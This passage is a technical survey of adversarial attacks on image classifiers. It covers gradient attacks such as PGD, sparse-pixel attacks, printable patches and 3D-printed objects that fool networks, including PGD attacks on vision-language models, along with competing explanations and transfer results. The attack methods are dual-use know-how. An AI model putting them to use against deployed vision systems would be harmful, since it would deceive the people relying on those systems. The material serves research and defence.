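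On ImageNet, changing a picture to move it away from its correct label often only gives it a similar one, such as another breed of sled dog. To get more striking errors, Kurakin and colleagues also moved pictures towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. They tested all the methods on Inception v3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, using the 50,000 validation photographs. The one-step method halved the share of pictures whose top label was correct even at ε = 2, but raising ε to 32 hardly reduced that share further. Taking repeated steps towards the least likely label made the network mislabel most pictures even when ε was fairly small.

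The version that became standard is projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set it out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where *α* is the step size and Π, the projection, returns the picture to the nearest one within the allowed limit. With a limit per pixel, this is the same trimming that Kurakin and colleagues used. If a pixel began at 0.50, ε is 0.3 and a step takes it to 0.81, the projection moves it back to 0.80. The main addition is that the search starts from a random point within the limit, and the attacker can run it again from other points and keep the worst result. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3.

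An attack of this kind could easily get stuck at a mediocre result. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures. For each picture, the runs ended at many different images, but the final loss was nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that a few far more damaging images could still exist where such attacks would not find them.

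Attacks on ordinary networks hardly need the extra steps. In the same paper, one fast step at ε = 0.3 cut a normally trained MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2 to 6.4 per cent. The extra steps matter more against networks trained to resist attack. One such network on CIFAR-10 kept 56.1 per cent accuracy against a single step but 45.8 per cent against 20 steps of PGD, so testing it only with the fast method would have overstated its safety.

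### How undefended networks fare now

Researchers still use PGD as a basic test. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers under 100 steps of PGD and under AutoAttack, both with ε = 4/255. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, two of which are versions of PGD. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), most work on defences now reports each network's accuracy both on untouched pictures and under a standard attack such as AutoAttack.

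Networks without a defence can still fail completely. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) includes tests of two ordinary face classifiers, a ResNet-152 and a smaller ResNet-18, which labelled 95.8 and 95.0 per cent of untouched test pictures correctly. With ε = 0.031, about 8 steps of an 8-bit image, AutoAttack reduced both networks' accuracy to zero on 1,024 pictures. Square, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. On its own, it reduced accuracy to 0.2 per cent for the larger network and zero for the smaller one.

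Networks keep more of their accuracy when the limit on the change is tighter. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), normally trained networks labelled photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. With a limit of 0.25, a ResNet-50 fell from 79.0 to 45.9 per cent accuracy and a VGG-16 from 82.5 to 41.4 per cent. The limit is probably the straight-line distance between the original and changed pictures, since other tests in the paper use limits up to 3, too large for a change to one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. If so, the typical change to each colour value of a 224 by 224 picture is about a sixth of an 8-bit step.

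The same attack works on models that give written answers to questions about pictures. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used PGD to alter the pictures given to two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, and both answered less accurately. Llama was less accurate than LLaVA on unaltered pictures, but its accuracy fell less under attack, especially when the perturbations were large.

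### Changing a few pixels a lot

Other attackers accept a visible change but alter as few pixels as they can. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) did this to handwritten digits in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, setting each altered pixel to full brightness. The altered digits that Zhou and Firestone collected were made with this method.

The method first computes how each pixel affects the score of every label. It then looks for pixels that would raise the target label's score and lower the combined score of the other labels. Few single pixels do both, so it considers them in pairs. Suppose brightening one pixel changes the target's score by +5 and the others' combined score by +0.1, while brightening another changes them by −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel does both alone, but together they change the target's score by +4.5 and the others' by −5.9. The method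 brightens the best pair, recomputes the effects, and repeats until the label changes or it has altered 14.5 per cent of the picture.

Papernot and colleagues tried to make a network based on LeNet misclassify 30,000 digits as each of the nine other digits, and succeeded in 97.1 per cent of the 270,000 attempts. On average, a successful image had 4.02 per cent of its 784 pixels altered, or about 32. If all 32 go from black to white, the straight-line distance is 5.7, twice that between the closest 4 and 9. Yet participants in an online test still named 90 per cent of the digits correctly when less than 14.29 per cent of the pixels were altered, compared with 95.3 per cent for unaltered digits. When more pixels were altered, they named 71 per cent correctly.

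The bright specks are easy to see, though the method leaves most of the picture unchanged. A program can also detect the specks. Papernot and colleagues found that neighbouring pixels always differed more in the altered digits than in the originals. Darkening pixels instead seemed harder to notice but succeeded only 64.7 per cent of the time. The researchers did not test whether the digits still fool the network after rotation or rescaling.

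The same program can also start from an empty picture, as the search for a fooling image does. Papernot and colleagues ran it this way once for each target digit and could clearly recognise the target in the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5. So a search guided by a network's scores doesn't always produce a meaningless pattern, at least on small pictures of digits.

### Surviving a camera

All these attacks assume that the network receives the exact pixel values the attacker chose, but a camera changes those values. Kurakin and colleagues printed their altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight in front of them, and ran the photographs through Inception v3. The table shows the percentage of successful adversarial examples that the network labelled correctly again after printing and photographing. Each figure comes from at most 102 pictures, so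 small differences mean little.

| ε (out of 255) | One step | Repeated steps | Repeated steps towards the least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5 | 40.4 | 72.2 |
| 8 | 33.3 | 52.1 | 86.3 |
| 4 | 46.7 | 52.4 | 90.3 |
| 2 | 61.1 | 71.7 | 82.1 |

The cruder one-step changes survived best at every limit. Repeated steps produce finer patterns that depend on exact pixel values, and printing destroys more of them. In separate tests on the image files, changing the brightness or contrast had little effect on the adversarial examples, but blurring, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90 per cent of those made by repeated steps.

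Subtle changes can survive printing if the attacker plans for it. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a similar experiment in which printing destroyed ordinary one-step and PGD perturbations with limits of 2 to 16 out of 255. When the researchers instead computed the loss from the network's predictions after the physical distortion, accuracy on the photographed prints often fell to zero. The adjusted pictures worked poorly as digital files, which had not undergone that distortion.

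A patch attack adds a conspicuous square of noise to a photograph and leaves the rest unchanged. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) used a square of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2 per cent of the picture, placed near a corner so that it didn't cover the main object. Each step in computing the noise raised the score of the target class and lowered that of the label the network currently ranked highest.

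When a patch was made for one photograph and one position, moving it by a single pixel restored the original label with high confidence. Karmon and colleagues therefore made other patches by choosing a random photograph and position at every step, so that only patterns that worked in many settings would persist. They then put these patches in the corner of 100 new photographs. Inception v3 gave the target label in 74.1 per cent of cases when the patches had valid pixel values. It did so in 89 per cent when the values could go beyond the range from black to white, but no image file or printout could contain such a patch.

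Many of the patches look a little like their target, with tiny patterns of fur or eyes. "Baseball" was an easy target and "volcano" was a hard one, perhaps because a small square can fit a ball's stitching but not the shape of a mountain. This is consistent with the small features that Nguyen and colleagues found in their fooling images. The patches work only on the network they were made for.

A patch for use in the physical world also has to work at different sizes and angles. *Adversarial Patch*, by Brown and colleagues, achieved this by randomly transforming the patch during the search, as *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) explains. An attacker can print such a patch and place it in front of a camera. But making the patch work in more conditions also makes it even easier to notice. Karmon and colleagues note that, to work in about 90 per cent of the tested conditions, it had to cover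 about 10 per cent of the picture, or about 35 per cent if disguised.

**Solid objects.** Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned the same idea into a general method, Expectation Over Transformation. Instead of raising the network's confidence for one exact image, it raises the average over many transformed versions:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

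Here *t* is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, and 𝔼 is the average over such transformations. The second term penalises visible change, with weight *λ*. It measures the distance *d* after the transformation, in a colour space designed so that equal distances look about equally different to people.

For flat pictures, the transformations were rotation, rescaling, shifting, changes in brightness and added noise. Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. Inception v3 gave the target label 96.4 per cent of the time on average.

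For solid objects, *x*′ is the colouring of the surface, and each transformation draws the object from a random viewpoint. The shape doesn't change. Across 200 combinations of object and target label, the network gave the target label for 83.4 per cent of the views. The researchers then made a turtle and a baseball with a colour 3D printer and took 100 photographs of each from many angles. The network labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 and correctly in 10. It labelled prints with normal colouring correctly every time.

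A perturbation has to be larger to work across a wider range of views. One that still works when the picture is rotated by up to 30 degrees can be smaller than one that has to work under rotation, shifting and rescaling together. By the same colour measure, the average change to the solid objects was about a hundred times the change to the flat pictures.

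## Why are networks so confident about both kinds of image?

Researchers first suspected that perturbed images fool deep networks because the networks are extremely nonlinear, so their response changes abruptly from one image to the next, or because they fit their training examples too closely. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that the networks behave too much like a simple weighted sum, and applied the argument to fooling images as well. Later explanations involve what a network is trained to do, the patterns in the data, or how the network stores what it has learned. Most of them fit one kind of image better than the other.

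### Many small changes add up

Take a weighted-sum classifier like the one that told cats from dogs by four pixels. If *w* is the list of weights and *η* is the change to the picture, the new score is

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

As in the fast gradient sign method, the most damaging change moves every value by the full limit ε, and each value then adds ε times the size of its weight. With *n* values and an average weight size of *m*, the total shift is

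$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

The limit ε is the same for a small picture and a large one, but the shift grows with the number of values.

In an invented example, a colour picture of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 values, *m* is 0.01, and ε is 0.007, about the size of the change to the panda. The shift is then 10.8, which raises a label's probability from 0.05 to 0.9996. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.01, the typical shift from noise is εm√n, or about 0.03, which raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.051. The tailored change produces a shift √*n* times as large, here about 393 times. This fits the MNIST results of Szegedy and colleagues, whose networks were robust to random noise but failed under smaller tailored changes.

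The parts of a deep network are close to weighted sums, although the whole network is not one. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Designers chose such units because nearly linear networks are easier to train. To see how linear the result is, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a picture of a 4 step by step in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method and plotted a maxout network's scores for all ten digits. The curves consisted of straight pieces. The wrong labels also held over a wide range of ε, whereas an extremely irregular network should have made errors only in scattered pockets. Farther along the same line, the picture became meaningless and the scores became extreme.

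### Random inputs with confident labels

That line from a perturbed 4 to a meaningless input suggests how linearity could explain fooling images too. A weighted sum gets larger as its inputs get larger, whether or not they resemble anything. In the invented classifier above, static whose values are typically 1 away from zero gets a score of about 3.9 in favour of one label or the other, or 98 per cent confidence. Doubling all the values doubles the score and raises the confidence to 99.96 per cent.

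Goodfellow and colleagues tested real classifiers on such "rubbish class" inputs, 10,000 for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They drew every value at random from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any label a probability above 0.5.

| Classifier | Dataset | Errors (per cent) | Average confidence in errors (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
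| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35 | 92.8 |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit | MNIST | 68 | 87.9 |
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 59.8 | 70.8 |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0 | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 84.4 |

An RBF network measures how close an input is to stored points, and its response falls toward zero as the distance grows. It was the only classifier in the test that doesn't behave like a weighted sum, and it made no errors. Softmax is part of the cause, since the error rate fell in the second row, where the shares no longer had to sum to 1. But two thirds of the random inputs still got a confident label without softmax.

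These inputs are easier to make than the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, for two reasons. About two thirds of the MNIST values fall outside the range from black to white, so no image file could hold them. The test also accepts any label, and the labels were very uneven: 45.3 per cent of the errors on MNIST were labelled 5 and none were labelled 8. On CIFAR-10, almost half were labelled frog. To aim for a particular label, Goodfellow and colleagues added a single gradient step towards it. On CIFAR-10 this worked 75.3 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 24.7 per cent for airplanes to 100 per cent for frogs and trucks.

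They concluded that thousands of generations of evolution were unnecessary to fool a network, except perhaps on ImageNet, and that the regular shapes in the evolved pictures came from the search method. The almost blank SPOOF images later supported the second conclusion, because they reached similar confidence on ImageNet without any such shapes.

### Objections to the linear account

In the formula εmn, *m* can shrink as *n* grows, so a classifier with many pixels isn't necessarily fragile. Suppose someone enlarges every picture by turning each pixel into a block of four identical pixels, and divides every weight by four. Then *n* is four times as large and *m* is a quarter of what it was, so the shift is unchanged, and so are the scores of ordinary pictures. Fragility depends on how large the shift is compared with the usual gaps between scores. That depends on the weights training produces,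 and the linear account doesn't explain why training should produce fragile ones.

Networks also don't behave exactly like weighted sums. If they did, one gradient step would do all the damage possible within the limit, but Mądry and colleagues did more damage with many steps than with one to a network that had been hardened against attack. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that linearity does not explain all of their maxout network's mistakes. They also point out that a network with enough hidden units, unlike a linear classifier, can represent a function that stays flat around each training picture and changes only between them. Deep networks can therefore resist small changes, but ordinary training doesn't require them to.

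*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022) lists a competing explanation among earlier theories. Real pictures occupy only a region of all possible arrangements of pixels, and the boundary between two labels extends beyond that region and passes very close to it. A perturbation pushes a picture out of the region and across the boundary. This explanation needs no assumption about the number of pixels, but it doesn't explain why the boundary should pass so close.

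### The most likely label for an unlikely picture

To explain fooling images, Nguyen and colleagues also looked beyond the region of real pictures. Their leading hypothesis depends on the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model learns p(label | image), the probability of each label given the picture, and only has to draw boundaries between the classes. A generative model learns the probability of each combination of picture and label, so it can also be used to calculate p(image), the probability of coming across such a picture. The classifiers in their experiments were discriminative.

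Bayes' rule connects these quantities. For two classes A and B,

$$p(A \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid A)\,p(A)}{p(x \mid A)\,p(A) + p(x \mid B)\,p(B)}$$

Suppose both classes are equally common, and a strange image *x* has a likelihood of 10⁻⁵⁰ under A and 10⁻⁵⁵ under B. The equal class probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$p(A \mid x) = \frac{10^{-50}}{10^{-50} + 10^{-55}} \approx 0.99999$$

The confidence in A is 99.999 per cent. A likelihood of 10⁻⁵⁰ means little by itself, because there are so many possible pictures that any particular one has a tiny likelihood. But suppose that ordinary pictures of A have likelihoods of around 10⁻²⁰. The strange image is then 10³⁰ times less likely than an ordinary picture of A, yet the confidence in A is still close to 100 per cent because the image fits B even worse. The calculation correctly shows which of the two classes is more likely, given that the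 image belongs to one of them.

A discriminative network can therefore assign a huge region of possible images to "robin", while the robins in its training data occupy a small part of that region. An image far from every boundary can get a higher confidence than a real robin. A generative model could lower its confidence when p(image) is low. Nguyen and colleagues could not test whether this would help, because the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet.

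Goodfellow and colleagues tested a generative model, the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, on perturbed MNIST digits. Its error rate was 0.88 per cent on untouched digits and 97.5 per cent on digits perturbed with ε = 0.25. So learning how the images are distributed was not enough to keep their labels stable. The test is less relevant to the hypothesis of Nguyen and colleagues, because it used only the model's labels and did not use p(image) to reject any input.

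A filter based on p(image) would also need a good estimate of that probability. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, cite studies in which generative models were highly confident about inputs from outside the class they were meant to model. They therefore thought it more promising to change how the classifier is trained than to add a generative model.

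### Confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network's confidence does not tend to fall as inputs get farther from its training data. Each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, and as long as none switches, the whole network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own weights.

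Multiplying all the values of almost any input *x* by a growing number *α* moves the input outwards along a straight line. Because there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, every label's score changes at a constant rate. If the rates differ, the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others grows without limit, so the softmax confidence for that label approaches 1.

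For example, suppose that in the final region label A scores 3*α* + 1 and label B scores 2*α* + 4. The gap is *α* − 3, so the labels tie at *α* = 3. At *α* = 10 the gap is 7 and the confidence in A is 99.9 per cent. At *α* = 20 the confidence is within one part in ten million of 100 per cent. Dividing all scores by a constant before softmax, a common way to make a network less confident, only means that *α* has to be larger to reach the same confidence. The proof requires that no region gives two labels exactly the same weights, and it would be surprising if ordinary training violated this condition.

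Hein and colleagues proved the reverse for RBF networks. Far from the training data, all the scores shrink towards zero, so the confidence spreads evenly over the labels. This agrees with the RBF network's perfect result on random inputs.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying a picture by 20 takes most of its pixels past white, and the theorem doesn't specify how large the multiplier *α* has to be. The evolved fooling images and the SPOOF images all stay within the valid range. The theorem also covers only networks made of piecewise linear parts. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has parts that are not piecewise linear, and SPOOF fooled it for every ImageNet class. So the theorem removes a reason to expect low confidence on strange inputs, but it doesn't explain why a few coloured specks on a black square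 are enough to make a network confident.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered a reason why training produces fragile weights: the fragile patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, scaled to average 0 with a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label,

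$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful after the most damaging change *δ* within the allowed limit,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A useful non-robust feature agrees with the label on average, but the worst small change makes that average agreement negative. Suppose one feature measures the shape of the ears and has an average agreement of 0.6. The worst small change lowers this to 0.4, which is still positive, so the feature is robust. Another feature measures a faint texture across thousands of pixels and has an average agreement of 0.5. Tiny changes to all those pixels add up, as in εmn, and lower the agreement to −0.7, so the texture now indicates the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards both features only for their agreement on unaltered pictures, so it does not favour the ear feature for being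 robust.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each picture in the CIFAR-10 training set, they chose a random target class, changed the picture slightly so that an ordinary network gave it the target label, and stored it under that label. A picture that clearly shows a dog might be labelled "ship", for example. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

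The second network scored up to 63.3 per cent on normal photographs, according to Menn and colleagues. It should have scored only about 10 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, if the perturbations had just exploited accidental quirks of the first network. It had therefore learned something about ships that holds for normal photographs, even though no person could see a ship in the pictures it learned from.

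The perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features, so the researchers made a second version of the dataset to address this possibility. They chose each target according to the original class instead of at random, so every dog, for example, becomes a "ship". The visible features of dogs then predict "ship" in training, which should mislead the network when it classifies a normal dog. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) takes the results as evidence that networks can learn non-robust features even when the robust ones point to a different class.

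Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They started with a randomly chosen picture and adjusted it until it produced the same response as another training picture in the last hidden layer of a network trained to resist attack. They then gave the adjusted picture the other picture's label. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted pictures had good accuracy on both normal and attacked test pictures. When they used an ordinary network to make the adjusted pictures, the new network had good accuracy on normal pictures but almost no resistance to attack. The results were the same when the new network had a different design. How easily a network can be attacked therefore depends on the patterns in its training data, not only on how it adds them up.

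Nakkiran wrote one of several replies to the paper, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (*Distill*, 2019). He constructed perturbed pictures that do not exploit non-robust features, and a network trained on them under their target labels does not learn to classify normal pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and say that their own does not rule out other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls perturbed pictures that do not use non-robust features "adversarial bugs". Only some perturbed examples therefore use real patterns in the data, which weakens any claim that non-robust features explain all of them.

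Goh objected that the definition of useful, non-robust features could include a feature that combines a robust, useful signal with a fragile, useless one. The robust part would predict the label, and an attack on the fragile part would break the feature. The combination would therefore count as useful and non-robust, although the fragile part predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their definition permits this, but they argue that their mislabelled dataset rules it out as the explanation, because perturbing only the useless part would have taught the new network nothing about normal pictures.

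Menn and colleagues dispute the claim that people cannot understand the patterns. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, they computed perturbations with 270 networks, using ten noisy copies of the photograph, and averaged the 2,700 results. Averaging cancelled most of the noise and left the outlines of the original object in negative, because the perturbations had been partly subtracting the object from the photograph. Twelve people who saw the averaged patterns, inverted and with the contrast raised, chose the correct class from the 20 options 80.7 per cent of the time. A network not used to make the patterns classified 56 per cent of them correctly, but only 5.5 per cent of patterns made with a single network, which is close to guessing.

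The averaged patterns still fooled networks. With a change of 0.02 per value, they cut the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8 to 13.2 per cent. So at least part of an effective perturbation can consist of features that people recognise. But averaging favours what the 270 networks have in common, and may remove non-robust features that only some of them use.

All these experiments concern perturbed pictures. Fooling images made of static could contain the same kind of fragile pattern, which would explain why people see nothing in them. The nearly blank images made to fool OpenCLIP would fit that description, since most of them stopped working after JPEG compression. But the stitching on the evolved "baseball" is plainly visible, and erasing some of the repeated elements in such images lowered the confidence only slightly. A search for high confidence can evidently also produce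 images with robust features that aren't arranged into an object.

### More features than dimensions

Researchers have recently looked for the weakness in how networks store features. A layer with 512 units describes each picture with 512 numbers, so it has room for 512 directions at right angles. A network can represent more features than that if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which has to distinguish the thousand ImageNet classes using 512 numbers.

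The cost is interference. If feature *i* has the direction *v*ᵢ and is active to the degree *a*ᵢ, then reading feature *j* from the layer's activity *h* gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The second term is the error that the other features add. Suppose a hundred features each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.1. In an ordinary picture, three of them are active at 0.5 each and add 0.15, which the network can learn to ignore. An attacker who activates all hundred at 0.1 each adds 1.0, as much as a fully active gibbon feature. This sum has the same form as εmn, with overlapping features inside the network in place of pixels.

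Stevinson and colleagues built small networks in which they could compute this interference exactly. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the right label was the class with the most evidence. A narrow middle layer forced the classes to share dimensions, so their representations overlapped. The researchers calculated the best possible perturbation from these overlaps and compared it with the one PGD found. The two pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions gave 0. When the middle layer had one dimension per class, the overlaps disappeared and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

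They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. A perturbation that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", in line with the overlaps between those classes. Across many attacks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions to represent the ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. In networks without a narrow layer, the correlation also rose when a standard penalty on large weights made the network use fewer of its dimensions.

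Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of perturbed adversarial examples. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The more features a network packed into each dimension, the more an attack damaged its output, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack. Training the networks on attacked inputs also reduced the number of features per dimension.

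The true features of a real network are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition in ResNet-18 indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a layer's activity from a few learned features at a time. The autoencoders did this better for versions of ResNet-18 that resist attack, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. Images perturbed with PGD also activated 2.8 times as many learned features in the last stage as unperturbed images did. Gorton and Lewis couldn't change superposition directly in a real network, so they couldn't measure how much it contributes to the network's vulnerability to attack.

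Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this account with non-robust features. He gave a similar toy network 30 strong features, treated as robust, and 70 weak ones, treated as non-robust. Networks trained on attacked inputs dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings he tried, while networks trained normally kept every feature at two of them. This suggests that networks become resistant to attack by giving up non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack. But the set-up almost guarantees the result, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and the limit on an attack was a tenth of the input's average length, roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could have.

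Evidence from larger networks is mixed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that Bereska and colleagues, who counted features differently, found the opposite trend: on simple tasks, networks with ample capacity could become more resistant while using more features. It also reports that the vision transformers of Stevinson and colleagues had about the same low resistance to attack at every width of the narrow layer. Wider layers should have helped if overlap between the classes were the main weakness, although features could still overlap in earlier layers, where nobody measured them. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved how often this happens in practice.

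None of these studies tested fooling images, but the mechanism could apply to them. A meaningless image can activate features in combinations that no photograph produces, and nothing limits how strongly it activates them.

### One cause or two?

A near-linear response is the best candidate for a common cause, since it makes a score rise when many tiny changes push it in the same direction and also when an input lies far from the training data. The RBF network lacks this property, so it can test the explanation. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25, it still mislabelled 55.4 per cent of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on untouched digits. It had also accepted none of the random inputs. Removing the linear response thus removed the high confidence for both kinds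 of image.

This was one small network on MNIST, and RBF units generalise poorly to pictures that differ from the training data because they respond only near their stored points. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper RBF networks, those that resisted perturbation failed to fit even their training data. Still, the result suggests that the confidence and the change of label have partly separate causes. High confidence in both kinds of image can come from a response that keeps growing however unfamiliar the input is. The change of label in a perturbed picture also requires the label to depend on details small enough to reverse without anyone noticing. Non-robust features and superposition are proposed explanations for that dependence.

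## Do these images fool networks they were not made for?

Training starts from random weights, so two training runs never produce exactly the same network. An image that fools one network might therefore exploit an accident of that run. Szegedy and colleagues thought it natural to expect this. To test it, they took images made to fool one network, the source network, and ran them through other networks. An image transfers if it also fools another network.

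### Any error or the same error

Suppose someone alters a photograph of a dog until the source network labels it "ship". A second network might label it "truck", which is an error but not the intended one. Researchers call this untargeted transfer. In targeted transfer, the second network also answers "ship". Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, write the two conditions as

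$$\arg\max_i f_t^i(x') \neq y \qquad \text{and} \qquad \arg\max_i f_t^i(x') = y^t$$

where *x*′ is the altered picture, *f*ₜⁱ is the second network's confidence in label *i*, *y* is the correct label and *y*ᵗ is the target. Both conditions apply only to pictures that have already fooled the source. If 80 of 100 altered pictures fool the source and 20 of those 80 also fool the second network, the transfer rate is 25 per cent.

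The targeted condition is much harder to meet by luck. Of a thousand labels, 999 are wrong for the dog, and only one of those is "ship". An untargeted rate also needs to be compared with the error rate from random noise of the same size, since such noise causes some errors.

### Small networks and handwritten digits

Szegedy and colleagues first compared several classifiers trained on MNIST. Two of them had two hidden layers each, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200, and both labelled every unaltered training digit correctly. The smaller network mislabelled 20.3 per cent of the digits perturbed to fool the larger one, and the larger network mislabelled 6.6 per cent of those perturbed to fool the smaller one. Random noise caused no errors in either network, although it was larger than the tailored changes, whose distortion was about 0.06.

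Some of the other rates were much higher, but they came from larger changes. Digits made to fool a linear classifier with a very strong penalty on large weights, at a distortion of 0.14, caused error rates of 47 to 48 per cent on the two deeper networks. Digits made to fool a linear classifier with a weak penalty, at a distortion of 0.062, caused error rates of only 2 to 4 per cent. So these rates depend heavily on the size of the change, not only on how alike the two classifiers are.

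All these classifiers had learned from the same digits, so Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits in half and trained new networks. Networks A and B had different designs but learned from the same half, while network C had A's design and learned from the other half. The table shows each network's error rate on test digits perturbed to fool A and, for comparison, on test digits with random noise added. All three networks misclassified about 2 per cent of unaltered test digits.

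| Change to the digits | Errors on B (new design, same half) | Errors on C (same design, other half) |
|---|---|---|
| Made for A, distortion 0.062 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Made for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 98 | 43 |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Changing the training digits reduced transfer more than changing the design did. At its original size, the perturbation affects C barely more than noise does, but the effect is clear when the perturbation is enlarged. This makes sense because the original search was for the smallest change that would fool A, which puts the image just past A's boundary between two labels. C's boundary may lie slightly farther out.

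These networks were not convolutional, so the results are little evidence of how often images transfer between CNNs. Adversarial examples can also transfer to models that are not neural networks. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* cites work in which pictures made to fool a CNN could also fool a decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. Serban and colleagues report that linear models and decision trees are more vulnerable to one another's adversarial examples than deep networks are.

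### Photographs and five larger networks

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested targeted and non-targeted transfer separately on ImageNet. They used five networks (ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. For the targeted tests, they chose a target label for each photograph by hand, with a meaning far from that of the correct label.

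The perturbations were large, with a typical change per colour value of about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255. That is roughly 14 times the change that made AlexNet output "ostrich". The table gives percentages. The lowest and highest values in each range come from different source networks.

| Tested network | Errors from random noise | Errors, one source | Target label, one source | Target label, four sources |
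|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 17 | 61–81 | 1–4 | 38 |
| ResNet-101 | 14 | 62–87 | 1–2 | 43 |
| ResNet-50 | 22 | 66–83 | 0–3 | 46 |
| VGG-16 | 26 | 79–81 | 1–2 | 24 |
| GoogLeNet | 33 | 82–95 | 1 | 11 |

Most pictures made to cause any error on one network also caused an error on another, but the second network almost never gave the specific wrong label that a picture was made to produce. Making the changes larger, about 31 per pixel value, did not help. Even when Liu and colleagues counted the target label anywhere in the second network's top five, the highest rate was 11 per cent.

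In this experiment, changes too small to see rarely fooled networks other than the one they were made for. When the typical change was between 1.2 and 1.6, the pictures fooled that network every time, but the others labelled 84 to 100 per cent of them correctly.

The last column of the table comes from a method that attacks several networks at once. The search raises the average confidence that four networks give to the target label,

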